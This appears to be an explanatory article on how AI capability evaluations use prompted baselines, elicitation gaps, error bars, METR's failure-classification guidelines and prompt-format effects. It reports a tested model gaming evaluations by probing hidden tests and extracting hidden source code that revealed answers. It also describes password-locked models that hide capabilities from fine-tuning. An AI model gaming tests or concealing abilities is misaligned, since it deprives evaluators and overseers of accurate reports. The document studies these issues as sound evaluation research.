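# Prompted baselines in AI capability evaluation: why testing starts with them and when they understate what a model can do

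## What a prompted baseline is and what its score means

A prompted baseline is the score a language model gets on a test when evaluators only write instructions for it and leave the model itself unchanged. AI developers and outside testers use these scores to judge what a model can do, including harmful things such as breaking into a computer network. A high score means the model did the tasks, unless the answers leaked or it guessed well. A low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have misread the instructions or refused to try, or a bug in the test software may have cut off half its answer. Elicitation is any effort to get a model to show the ability it has.

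### The model, the prompt and the software around them

A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and writes a continuation one short piece (a token) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets during training, determine which continuation it writes.

A prompt can include more than a question. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt with an example response to a similar question. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, and they call prompting without examples zero-shot. An evaluator can also ask for a chain of thought, which is reasoning that the model writes out step by step before it answers. Each new token depends on the text so far, so later steps can use the intermediate results the model has written. Newer "reasoning" models write out their reasoning by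 default, though users can often turn this off.

A scaffold is the program around a model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it can take in at one time) and lets it act in steps. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, built several scaffolds around OpenAI's GPT-4 to see how much scaffolding matters. The simplest used a short prompt to explain the situation and the format for actions. After each reply, the program ran any command it contained and sent the output back to the model. The most elaborate scaffold had the model propose eight actions at every step and carried out the one that a separate model rated highest.

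Developers usually train a model in stages before an evaluator gets it. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A base model given an exam question may well continue with another exam question rather than an answer. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further and changing its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it makes its own attempts, a person or a program grades them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use both methods to turn a base model into an instruction-trained one, and they commonly train it to refuse harmful requests as well.

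Those refusals interfere with measuring dangerous abilities, so developers sometimes prepare a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, lists a leftover aversion to harmful tasks as one reason a helpful-only model might still underperform, but argues that including a few dangerous tasks in the training would probably remove the aversion.

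"Unchanged weights" means weights that the evaluator did not change, though the developer may have changed them a great deal. The choice of version can affect the score more than anything the evaluator writes. Using the same simple scaffold on 195 moderately easy tasks, METR measured a success rate of 5% for the base version of GPT-4, which had a demonstration in its prompt, and 30% for the version that OpenAI released in June 2023. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thought better ones would narrow the difference, but testing only the base model would still have given a poor idea of what GPT-4 could do.

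### The score as a function of three things

It helps to write the measured score as

S(M, e, T)

where M is the model, e the elicitation method and T the set of tasks. For tasks that a model either solves or fails, S is the fraction solved. The middle term covers the prompt, the scaffold and the budget: how many tokens the model may spend, what tools it has, how many tries it gets. Tries alone can change the picture. Evaluators write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and a task that a model solves in one attempt out of ten has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, if the attempts are independent.

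People often quote a score as S(M, T), or even as a property of M alone. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration. Their audit of the academic literature found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off. The audit covers reporting and does not show that any particular result is wrong. But a reader who does not know e cannot tell whether a low S reflects the model's limits or the elicitation.

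Fine-tuning fits the same notation. Let e be a pair (p, f), where p stands for the prompt together with scaffold and budget, and f for a fine-tuning recipe, with "none" as one of the permitted recipes. Then

max over p of S(M, (p, none), T) ≤ max over p and f of S(M, (p, f), T)

The inequality holds because the longer list of options includes every prompt without fine-tuning, so its best entry is at least as good as the best entry on the shorter list. This is true however well fine-tuning works. If every recipe made the model worse, the best choice of f would be "none" and the two sides would be equal.

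The inequality compares the best prompt with the best fine-tuning run, so a particular run can still score below a prompt. The run may use poor examples or too few of them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. When they then fine-tuned these models on a weaker model's answers, the models often performed far worse than they did with the password alone, however many examples were used. An evaluator who reports "we fine-tuned it and it still failed" has therefore given the result of one run, which may be well below the best that fine-tuning can achieve.

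### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the best score reachable by a stated set of elicitation methods. If e₀ is the method behind the measured score and E is the set, then

gap = (max over e in E of S(M, e, T)) − S(M, e₀, T)

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of tasks with the first prompt an evaluator writes. After a week of trying other prompts, the evaluator finds one that gives 42%. A colleague then fine-tunes the model on similar tasks, and it reaches 70%. If E contains only the prompts the evaluator tried, the first score has a gap of 12 points. If E also contains the fine-tuning run, the first score has a gap of 40 points and the best prompt has a gap of 28. All three figures are correct, so the model's "elicitation gap" is undefined unless the report states what E contains.

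What belongs in E is partly a matter of judgement. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the British government's AI Security Institute lists prompts that encourage a model to break a task into parts, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise each other's work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead bases the set on what a motivated bad actor would do, and its target is the score a model could reach with as much enhancement, including fine-tuning, as that actor would carry out. The paper acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that the appropriate amount of effort is an open question.

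So the maximum in the formula covers only the methods people thought of. According to the abstract of *The Elicitation Game*, researchers have in numerous cases drawn latent abilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release. A measured gap is a lower bound on the gap a more inventive team would find.

### Telling a gap from noise

Some differences between scores are just luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks that the evaluators might have used. For n independent tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, the standard error of a score s is then

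√( s(1 − s) / n )

For a score of 30% on 100 tasks, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the score is compatible with a success rate of about 21% to 39% on the wider pool of tasks.

To compare two scores from separate sets of tasks, one adds the squared standard errors and takes the root. For the invented model, with 100 tasks behind each score, this gives:

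| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt (30%) to best prompt (42%) | 12 points | −1 to 25 |
| Best prompt (42%) to fine-tuned (70%) | 28 points | 15 to 41 |
| First prompt (30%) to fine-tuned (70%) | 40 points | 27 to 53 |

The gain from fine-tuning is clear. The gain from the better prompt could be nothing at all.

Using the same 100 tasks for both prompts usually makes the comparison more precise, because hard tasks tend to be hard for both, so the luck of drawing harder or easier tasks cancels out. Miller recommends computing the difference task by task for this reason. Suppose the better prompt solved 14 tasks that the first had failed and failed 2 that the first had solved. The net gain is still 12 points, but its standard error falls from 6.7 to 3.8, and the interval now runs from roughly 4 to 20 points, which excludes zero.

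The formula can also understate the uncertainty. When questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, they carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On one reading test, Miller found a standard error three times the naive figure. In its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR (2024) also reports large variation in success between runs of the same agent on the same prompt, even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness from the model's choice of words. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this variation, but not the uncertainty from which tasks the test happens to contain.

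Small tests with scores near zero, which are common for dangerous abilities, need a different formula. If a model fails all 20 tasks, the formula above gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this failure in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They also show by simulation that even with 100 tasks, the standard 95% interval contains the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For a score of 0 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

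Reporting the best score from several prompts tends to overstate performance, because the highest score is partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prompts, each on a different set of 100 tasks, and all of them would score exactly 30% in the long run. The highest of the twenty scores will on average be about 39%, creating a nine-point "elicitation gap" by chance alone. The effect is usually smaller when the prompts are tested on the same tasks, because chance affects their scores in partly the same way, but it doesn't vanish. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured the same bias in a related problem, choosing the best of 21 models for each question based on ten answers per model. It inflated their accuracy estimates by up to 8.7%.

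The standard protection is to choose prompts and scaffolds on one set of tasks and score them on another. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) recommends that evaluators improve their prompts and scaffolds on a dev suite and take the final score from a separate test suite. It makes an exception for spurious failures, which a small general fix would remove, such as a refusal, a formatting error or a truncated instruction. METR recommends fixing these even on the test suite, because they have little to do with ability. It describes the guidelines as informed guesses that it has not yet confirmed by experiment.

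In METR's own study of GPT-4, all the further work on scaffolds raised the success rate from 30% to 38% (each ±6 points), which METR did not consider a statistically significant increase. The 38% is also not a purely prompted score, because the best scaffold used a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4 as its scoring model.

### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues informally define what it means for a model to have a capability, and say they know of no rigorous definition. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" excludes prompts that effectively supply the capability themselves. The capability is hidden from a particular party, such as an auditor, if such a prompt exists but that party does not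 know it.

Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable. If the model translates well under it, the knowledge must have been in the weights, since the prompt contains no French vocabulary. A prompt that includes a French–English dictionary doesn't count, because success would show only that the model can look words up.

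Most real prompts fall somewhere between these two. Giving five translated words as examples seems harmless if none of them is in the test, because they show the format and the model must still supply the vocabulary. A page of advice on a harder task, such as finding flaws in software, is more doubtful, since sufficiently detailed advice solves the task for the model. METR treats a failure as spurious if the model only lacked a few generally applicable facts, such as the current date or how its tools work, and the evaluator may add those facts to every prompt. It treats the failure as real if the model needed a hint specific to one task. The dictionary is hard to classify under this rule, because the same text would serve every task in the test and only its size keeps it from being "a few facts". Two careful evaluators could still disagree about what is "reasonable".

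This definition also means that one good prompt is enough to prove a model has a capability, but failed prompts can't prove it lacks one, however many are tried, because, as Greenblatt and colleagues note, a hard-to-find prompt might still do better. In the invented case, if the rise from 30% to 42% was real, the evaluator couldn't see that extra performance until the week's work produced the better prompt. The 42% score doesn't show whether another prompt would raise performance further.

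By this definition, the model already possessed the ability to score 70% before fine-tuning if some reasonable prompt, even an undiscovered one, would also have reached that score. Otherwise it did not, even if the fine-tuning took only an afternoon. Whether the training revealed an ability or taught one is a separate question. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that "possess" leaves out capabilities that fine-tuning could easily elicit. Their definition fits a model that outsiders can use only by sending it prompts. If anyone can download the model's weights, or its developer sells fine-tuning as a service, a user may be able to get the 70% whether or not the model "possessed" it beforehand.

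## Why evaluators start with prompting, and what they do next

Evaluators commonly begin by prompting, even though fine-tuning can raise a score that stays low under every prompt. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, describes the usual quick assessment, in which evaluators put hundreds of questions to a model and a program scores the answers. This requires no training data or access to the weights. Evaluators can also test the same unchanged model on chemistry and hacking on the same day, whereas fine-tuning for each would mean collecting two sets of examples, training two copies and checking both.

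Outside testers can have very little time. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, took two weeks in November 2025. On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and that it should ideally rerun everything. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. With a prompted test, an evaluator can run the same program on the corrected model. An evaluator who had fine-tuned the earlier version would also have had to repeat the training.

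### What a first run is good for

A first run also checks the test itself. When METR (2026) revised its suite of software tasks in January, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring code had errors. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports a small fault in the scoring code, which rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. Reinforcement learning on those scores would have trained the model to avoid line breaks.

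Evaluators may also be given a degraded version of the model, for example because the company hosting it stores the weights at lower numerical precision. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a good-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of this problem. The network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises evaluators to begin with small runs and compare the results with scores published by the developer or others. A large discrepancy is a reason to look for a fault before spending money on the full test.

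Finally, the first scores show where further work could be useful. If a model solves 95 tasks out of 100, fine-tuning can add five at most, and the evaluator needs harder tasks. Evaluators call a test saturated once it no longer separates the strongest models. By January 2026 METR had enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and still had relatively few that the latest models could not do. If a model solves only 10 or 40 tasks out of 100, the evaluator has more to learn about what it can do, and many failed attempts to read.

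### High scores and low scores

One success can show that a model has an ability. Failures can't prove that it lacks one, but they do make it less likely.

Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. If the model has the ability, the first prompt will bring it out 60% of the time. If the model lacks it, no prompt will. A success then settles the question. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is

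0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

If a worse prompt brings out the ability only 20% of the time, the probability that the model has the ability is still 44% after a failure, slightly below the evaluator's starting estimate. So how strongly a low score counts against the ability depends on how likely the prompt was to bring it out, which the evaluator usually doesn't know.

The calculation assumes that a model without the ability never succeeds, but a model that saw the answers in training can succeed without it. METR's elicitation guidelines recommend looking for specific evidence of memorisation, such as long verbatim quotations from a published solution, a high score from an agent whose reasoning is poor or, on some tasks, a working program written without any debugging. An unusually good result is not enough by itself, because evaluators could then throw out the tasks on which a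 model did best and report a reassuringly low score.

Models can also get high scores by cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, to try to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. In some runs the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally marks such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The cheating shows some skill at finding weaknesses in test software, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the tasks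 honestly.

Low scores need investigating too. The AI Security Institute points out that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails but not why. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* adds that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks, or how much each extra unit of effort would help. To find out, someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did.

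### METR's elicitation guidelines

In March 2024 METR published a procedure for this follow-up work. METR wrote it mainly for autonomous abilities, such as completing a long software project without help, but intended it to work for other abilities too. The aim is to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without the evaluator having to do all of that work. The evaluator makes a basic effort, studies the failures that remain, and then corrects the score for those that would be easy to fix.

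The basic effort includes training, and METR tells evaluators to do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and "general agency", which roughly means pursuing a goal through many steps. The model also needs a chance to reason in writing, a command line, and some way to handle tasks too long for its context. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator should use whichever performs best. A model that is noticeably worse than the previous generation at following instructions or using its tools is not ready for testing.

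A purely prompted baseline does not meet this requirement. If the developer has already trained a released model to follow instructions and use tools, an outside evaluator could reasonably argue that the basic fine-tuning is done. But an evaluator who can only prompt has fewer options later in the procedure, where METR suggests removing the remaining failures by either training the model or improving the scaffold.

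The evaluator then runs the model on the dev suite, identifies the most important causes of failure, works on them and runs it again. METR's stopping rule requires the evaluator to have fixed or patched every spurious failure. For other failures, the evaluator can stop after addressing all the major types, or after addressing the top five and finding that new ones keep appearing.

During this work the evaluator sorts failures by how easily someone could remove them:

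| Class | What distinguishes it | Example | Treatment on the test suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix would work on almost any set of tasks | The agent refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Correct it |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but may cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either correct it, or work on it in the dev suite and leave what remains |
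| Real | No obvious fix exists | The agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure |

Bugs in the agent, the task or the computer system always count as spurious. Bad habits are harder to classify. For a habit to be spurious, an attentive person with no special expertise should be able to spot and correct it, and the mistakes should mostly go in the same direction. An agent that keeps giving up with most of its token budget unused has a spurious problem, because one reminder in every prompt might fix it. An agent that overestimates the resources some approaches need and underestimates what others need has a real problem, because no single reminder would correct both errors.

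Some apparent bugs count as tradeoffs. If a browsing tool fails to display part of one website, the evaluator could add code for that site, but doing this for every site would fit the agent to the test. METR also puts "real" in quotation marks. A "real" failure may come from a limit in the model or from a scaffold that nobody has yet made good enough.

METR gives three ways to correct a failure on the test suite. The evaluator can fix the cause and run the task again, correct the mistake and let the run continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The evaluator decides whether to correct tradeoffs while working on the dev suite, before seeing how many appear in the test suite.

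An outside reviewer can then go through the transcripts. Every run counted as a failure needs a summary of what went wrong and an acceptable reason for not correcting it. For example, the evaluator may have tried to fix that type of failure on the dev suite without success, or it may never have appeared there.

#### Red flags and the final declaration

METR lists several patterns that should make evaluators suspicious of a result. An agent's success rate should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. Poor results on easy tasks suggest bad elicitation, while occasional success on very hard ones suggests that a lucky guess can earn points. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated attempts at one task may be facing ambiguous instructions or software that sometimes crashes.

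Other red flags concern the evaluators. Rerunning or excluding spurious failures should not lower the total score, and METR treats a significant drop as evidence that someone is gaming the test. If an agent scores much higher on the dev suite than on the test suite, its scaffold may fit the dev tasks too closely. In that case METR suggests also testing a less specialised agent, which might do better on the test suite.

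Evaluators check the whole procedure by applying it to a reference model such as GPT-4 and seeing whether the score is reasonable. METR had not yet set a target for this score and planned to add one after a full trial.

At the end, the evaluators sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. They vouch only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain. METR accepts that another team might still try a hundred strategies and find one that works within a week. Ideally, METR would test the declaration afterwards by asking another team to try to beat the score.

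#### How far to trust the procedure

When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method. It had also not confirmed by experiment that the three classes are natural groups, or that failures in each class respond to further work as expected. Evaluators could check this directly by taking failures they have labelled spurious, making the fixes, and counting how many of the tasks the model then solves.

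METR lists the labour of finding and correcting failures by hand as a weakness. It also notes that an evaluator who mistakes real failures for spurious ones will overstate the model's ability, and one who makes the opposite mistake will understate it. The score will also be too low if the model has an easily fixable weakness that never shows up as a specific, identifiable failure.

### A worked example

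Suppose an evaluator runs an agent once on each of 100 test tasks. The agent succeeds on 20. After reading the other 80 transcripts, the evaluator labels 30 failures as spurious, 15 as tradeoffs and 35 as real. The guidelines allow several scores:

| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| No corrections | 20% |
| Count spurious failures as successes | 50% |
| Count spurious failures and tradeoffs as successes | 65% |
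| Fix spurious failures and rerun those tasks | 20% to 50%, perhaps 29% |
| Fix spurious failures and tradeoffs and rerun those tasks | 20% to 65%, perhaps 36% |

The 29% figure is the agent's success rate on the 70 tasks without spurious failures, of which it solved 20. It holds for all 100 tasks if the 30 spurious failures fell on tasks of ordinary difficulty, in which case the agent would solve about nine of those when they are rerun. The 36% figure comes from applying the same reasoning to the 55 tasks with neither spurious failures nor tradeoffs, of which the agent also solved 20.

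Counting a failed run as a success is therefore much more generous than rerunning it. Which is more accurate depends on when the run failed. If the agent found the right answer but wrote it in the wrong format, a rerun would very probably succeed, and counting the run as a success saves time. If the agent refused in its first reply, nobody knows whether it could have done the task. An evaluator who mainly fears underestimating the model might still count refusals as successes, but the report should then give 50% as an upper figure for the correction, not as the agent's result.

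### Building a targeted evaluation

The 35 real failures remain under every option. To learn more about them, the evaluator can build a targeted evaluation, which tests one specific ability with its own tasks, tools and elicitation effort. The evaluator decides what to build based on the transcripts.

Suppose 20 of the 35 failures happened on long tasks, where the agent lost track of something it had discovered earlier. The evaluator could write short, medium and long versions of a set of tasks, keeping the technical content the same, and see whether the success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The evaluator could then give the agent a tool for keeping notes. If the long versions become about as easy as the short ones, the original scaffold was limiting the agent. If they don't, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on separate long tasks and score it again on tasks it has not trained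 on.

The other 15 failures might come from mistakes about how computer networks work. Evaluators could test this with short questions, rather than longer tasks, to find which facts the model gets wrong. A second run with a reference manual would show whether the model can use the correct facts when it has them, and fine-tuning would show whether a modest amount of training removes the mistakes.

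A general test can also be a poor measure of a particular danger. METR says its 2024 suite measures something like the ability to do professional engineering and research across many fields, and isn't closely tied to specific threats. An agent could score 50% on it and be either good or very bad at the steps of a real attack.

In its example protocol, METR argues that when a score is high enough to reach a level of concern, the right response will often be to pause and build more thorough and targeted tests before taking expensive precautions against a risk that may not exist. If the level of concern in the worked example were 40%, the raw score of 20% would not trigger these tests, but the score of 50%, corrected by sorting the failures, would.

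METR warns that a developer that writes a new test after an unwelcome result has a strong incentive to write one its model will fail. METR wants independent experts, and where possible the public, to scrutinise such tests.

### How evaluators work now

Newer methods keep the cycle of running a model, reading its failures and improving the setup. The AI Security Institute uses a checklist across its research teams. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They fix egregious failures and try the prompting techniques that could help, making sure no test data leaks into the tuning. They also report the techniques that failed so colleagues don't repeat the work. The institute treats the parts of the job that rely more on intuition as evolving norms rather than fixed rules.

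The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: an exploratory set of about two to five items for trying things by hand, a tuning set with 70–80% of the items, and an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which nobody looks at until tuning is over. It considers tuning on the items used for the final score to be among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

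The split makes the score less precise. If the evaluation set contains 25 of 100 items, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, twice what it would be with all 100. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. An evaluator with thousands of questions can tune on a small fraction of them.

The network's guide discusses settings such as prompts, the randomness of the model's word choice, the amount of reasoning, the hosting company and whether safeguards are on, but does not include fine-tuning among them. This is partly because the guide deals mainly with automatically graded questions and leaves agents to other documents. Still, an evaluator could follow all of this advice without doing the basic fine-tuning that METR asked for in 2024. The guide builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency.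 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST invited comments on that draft until 31 March 2026, described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

METR has moved away from its 2024 guidelines on spurious failures. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version of the model and found that some tasks were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent lacked. Under the guidelines, these would be spurious failures to correct in the final score. METR instead kept its main estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes and separately reported an estimate of 3 hours 28 minutes that excluded seven problematic tasks. It called the correction highly biased because it had investigated only failures, which can reveal reasons to raise a score but not successes that came from faulty tasks.

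The correction also raised the estimate for GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, by about the same 28%. So the faulty tasks had made both models look weaker without changing the comparison between them. The 95% interval for the newer model ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, a range much larger than the change from removing the tasks.

METR has also tested models in their developers' own scaffolds, to see whether its scaffolds were holding the models back. In a February 2026 comparison, it ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and in ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. METR resampled the results many times to allow for chance, and Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's equivalent program, Codex, beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically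 significant.

METR checked the low scores in that comparison. Where a developer's program did much worse than METR's scaffold on a task, METR read the transcripts for technical faults and found the scoring error with line breaks. It also raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed more, but the preliminary estimate barely changed.

Some of the reassurance now comes from developers. For its June 2026 evaluation, METR received access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and instructions for setting up Codex. METR does not mention any fine-tuning of its own. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, it relied on OpenAI's statement that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. The declaration in the 2024 guidelines is similar,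 but the evaluator makes it. OpenAI is better placed to know what works on its own model, but it has an interest in the result, and METR had not independently verified the statement.

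## How prompts and answer formats change a score

METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and the developers' programs, but a little text around a question can change a score by more than 20 points. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave 500 competition mathematics problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that Alibaba had trained heavily on mathematics. The model solved 72.2% of them when the prompt contained only the problem. With the same weights, it solved 50.6% when the researchers wrapped each problem in the chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's words from a model's replies.

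### Losing points on questions a model can answer

A program called an answer extractor usually does the grading by searching the model's text for a final answer and comparing it with the answer key. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example in which two models calculate a runner's average speed. One ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The other puts the letter B inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. Both are right, but an extractor that recognizes only boxed answers marks the first one wrong.

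These errors are mostly correct answers marked wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) collected error rates from 58 studies of automatic graders. In mathematics, graders that follow fixed rules almost never accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 7% to 14% of correct ones. On general science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of correct answers. On MATH-500, the 500 problems that Wu and colleagues used, one such grader rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. With that grader, a model that solved 60% of the problems would score about 54%.

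A language model used as a grader can make the opposite error. One such grader rejected 16.2% of correct MATH-500 answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. With those error rates, the same tested model would score about 64%, close to its true score only because the two errors nearly cancel out.

Worked examples in the prompt help partly because they show the model where to put its answer. This matters most for base models, which may otherwise solve the problem and then keep writing, or give the answer in a form that the extractor doesn't recognise.

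A model can also lose points if the prompt asks for the answer alone, which leaves no room for reasoning, or if the evaluator's token limit cuts the reasoning off before it reaches an answer. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied this limit for three small reasoning models and found all of them very sensitive to it. Lyu had to exclude one small base model from the main result because nearly all its outputs hit the 2,048-token limit.

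Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, can also change a score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models on three mathematics tests at temperatures from 0 to 1, and accuracy varied by up to 15%. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but less stable ones. Another setting, which excludes unlikely tokens, changed accuracy by up to 8%.

Some of that movement is probably noise, even though the researchers averaged over several runs. Two of the three tests are small, with 30 and 40 problems, so one extra correct answer adds about three points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend running tests this small at least ten times and choosing the temperature separately for each model.

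Choosing the chat template separately for each model also matters. Qwen2.5-7B, a general base model from the same family, fell from 67.6% to 40.0% on MATH-500 when Wu and colleagues added the template. The version that Alibaba trained on conversations barely changed, from 72.8% to 72.2%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that leaving the template out lowers the scores of instruction-trained models. So an evaluator who uses one template for every model can put base models at a large disadvantage while appearing to treat all models equally.

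### Better prompts for the HELM benchmarks

HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford University, usually gives every model the same short prompt for each test. In November 2025, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues measured how much this lowers scores in *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. They wrote new prompts with DSPy, a software framework that divides a prompt into labelled fields and can search for better instructions and examples. They ran four models on seven benchmarks covering general reasoning, science, school mathematics and medicine, and scored the answers with HELM.

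The researchers tried four prompting methods. The simplest put HELM's instruction into DSPy's layout. Another added a field for reasoning before the answer. A third kept the reasoning field and added up to three worked examples, trying random combinations and keeping the one that did best on separate validation questions. The most elaborate method, MIPROv2, also had a language model write new instructions. One of these told the model that it was a medical expert in a busy emergency room and that a patient's life might depend on its accuracy.

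The average scores over the seven benchmarks, in percent, were:

| Model | HELM prompt | DSPy layout | With reasoning | Reasoning and examples | MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The three methods with reasoning beat HELM's prompt by 4 percentage points on average. This figure is the mean of all three, so it was not inflated by choosing whichever method scored highest by chance.

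Almost all of the gain came from letting the models reason. The new layout alone raised the models' average score from 64.6% to 64.9%. The reasoning field raised it to 68.5%, and the searches for better examples and instructions raised it to 68.6%. Those searches made every prompt about 1,700 tokens longer than HELM's, while the reasoning field added 164 tokens. For these models and tests, an evaluator could have gotten nearly all of the improvement by adding one instruction.

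The gains differed widely between tests. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patients' notes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 21.0% to 35.3% once it could reason. On HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, it started at 91.2% and gained one point. OpenAI's o3 Mini, the only one of the four models built to reason by default, gained about 2 points overall. Most newer models also reason by default, so a plain prompt probably lowers their scores less than it lowered those of the other three.

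Aali and colleagues also offer a mathematical account of why further changes to the prompt made so little difference. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the reasoning a model would write under one prompt and under another. The probability of any final answer can then change by at most

√(D/2)

If the model's most likely answer leads the next one by a margin m, and √(D/2) is less than m/2, the most likely answer stays the same. This holds for any two prompts, so it can explain the result only if reasoning also makes the margins larger, which the study argues but doesn't measure. The argument also averages over many possible lines of reasoning, whereas the experiment used temperature zero and followed only one.

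#### Did the rankings change?

The order of the four models on the overall average stayed the same, although o3 Mini's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrank from 6 points to 3. On three of the seven benchmarks, two models swapped places when Aali and colleagues compared each model's best score:

| Benchmark | Ahead with HELM's prompt | Ahead with each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general reasoning) | o3 Mini, 77.1 to 76.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 80.6 to 78.4 |
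| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 84.0 to 81.1 | GPT-4o, 90.7 to 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini, 34.0 to 21.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 35.3 to 34.7 |

Most of these leads are too small to trust. The 95% intervals on the individual scores are about 2 to 3 points either way, so only GPT-4o's final lead on GSM8K and o3 Mini's initial lead on MedCalc-Bench are clear. That 13-point MedCalc-Bench lead disappeared when both models had better prompts, so someone using HELM's score to choose a model for medical calculations would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

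HELM uses plain prompts to encourage developers to build models that work without special phrasing for each one. Plain prompts are also closer to what ordinary users type. A score from such a prompt can be a fair measure of everyday performance but a poor estimate of what the model can do.

### Random rewards that raised a score

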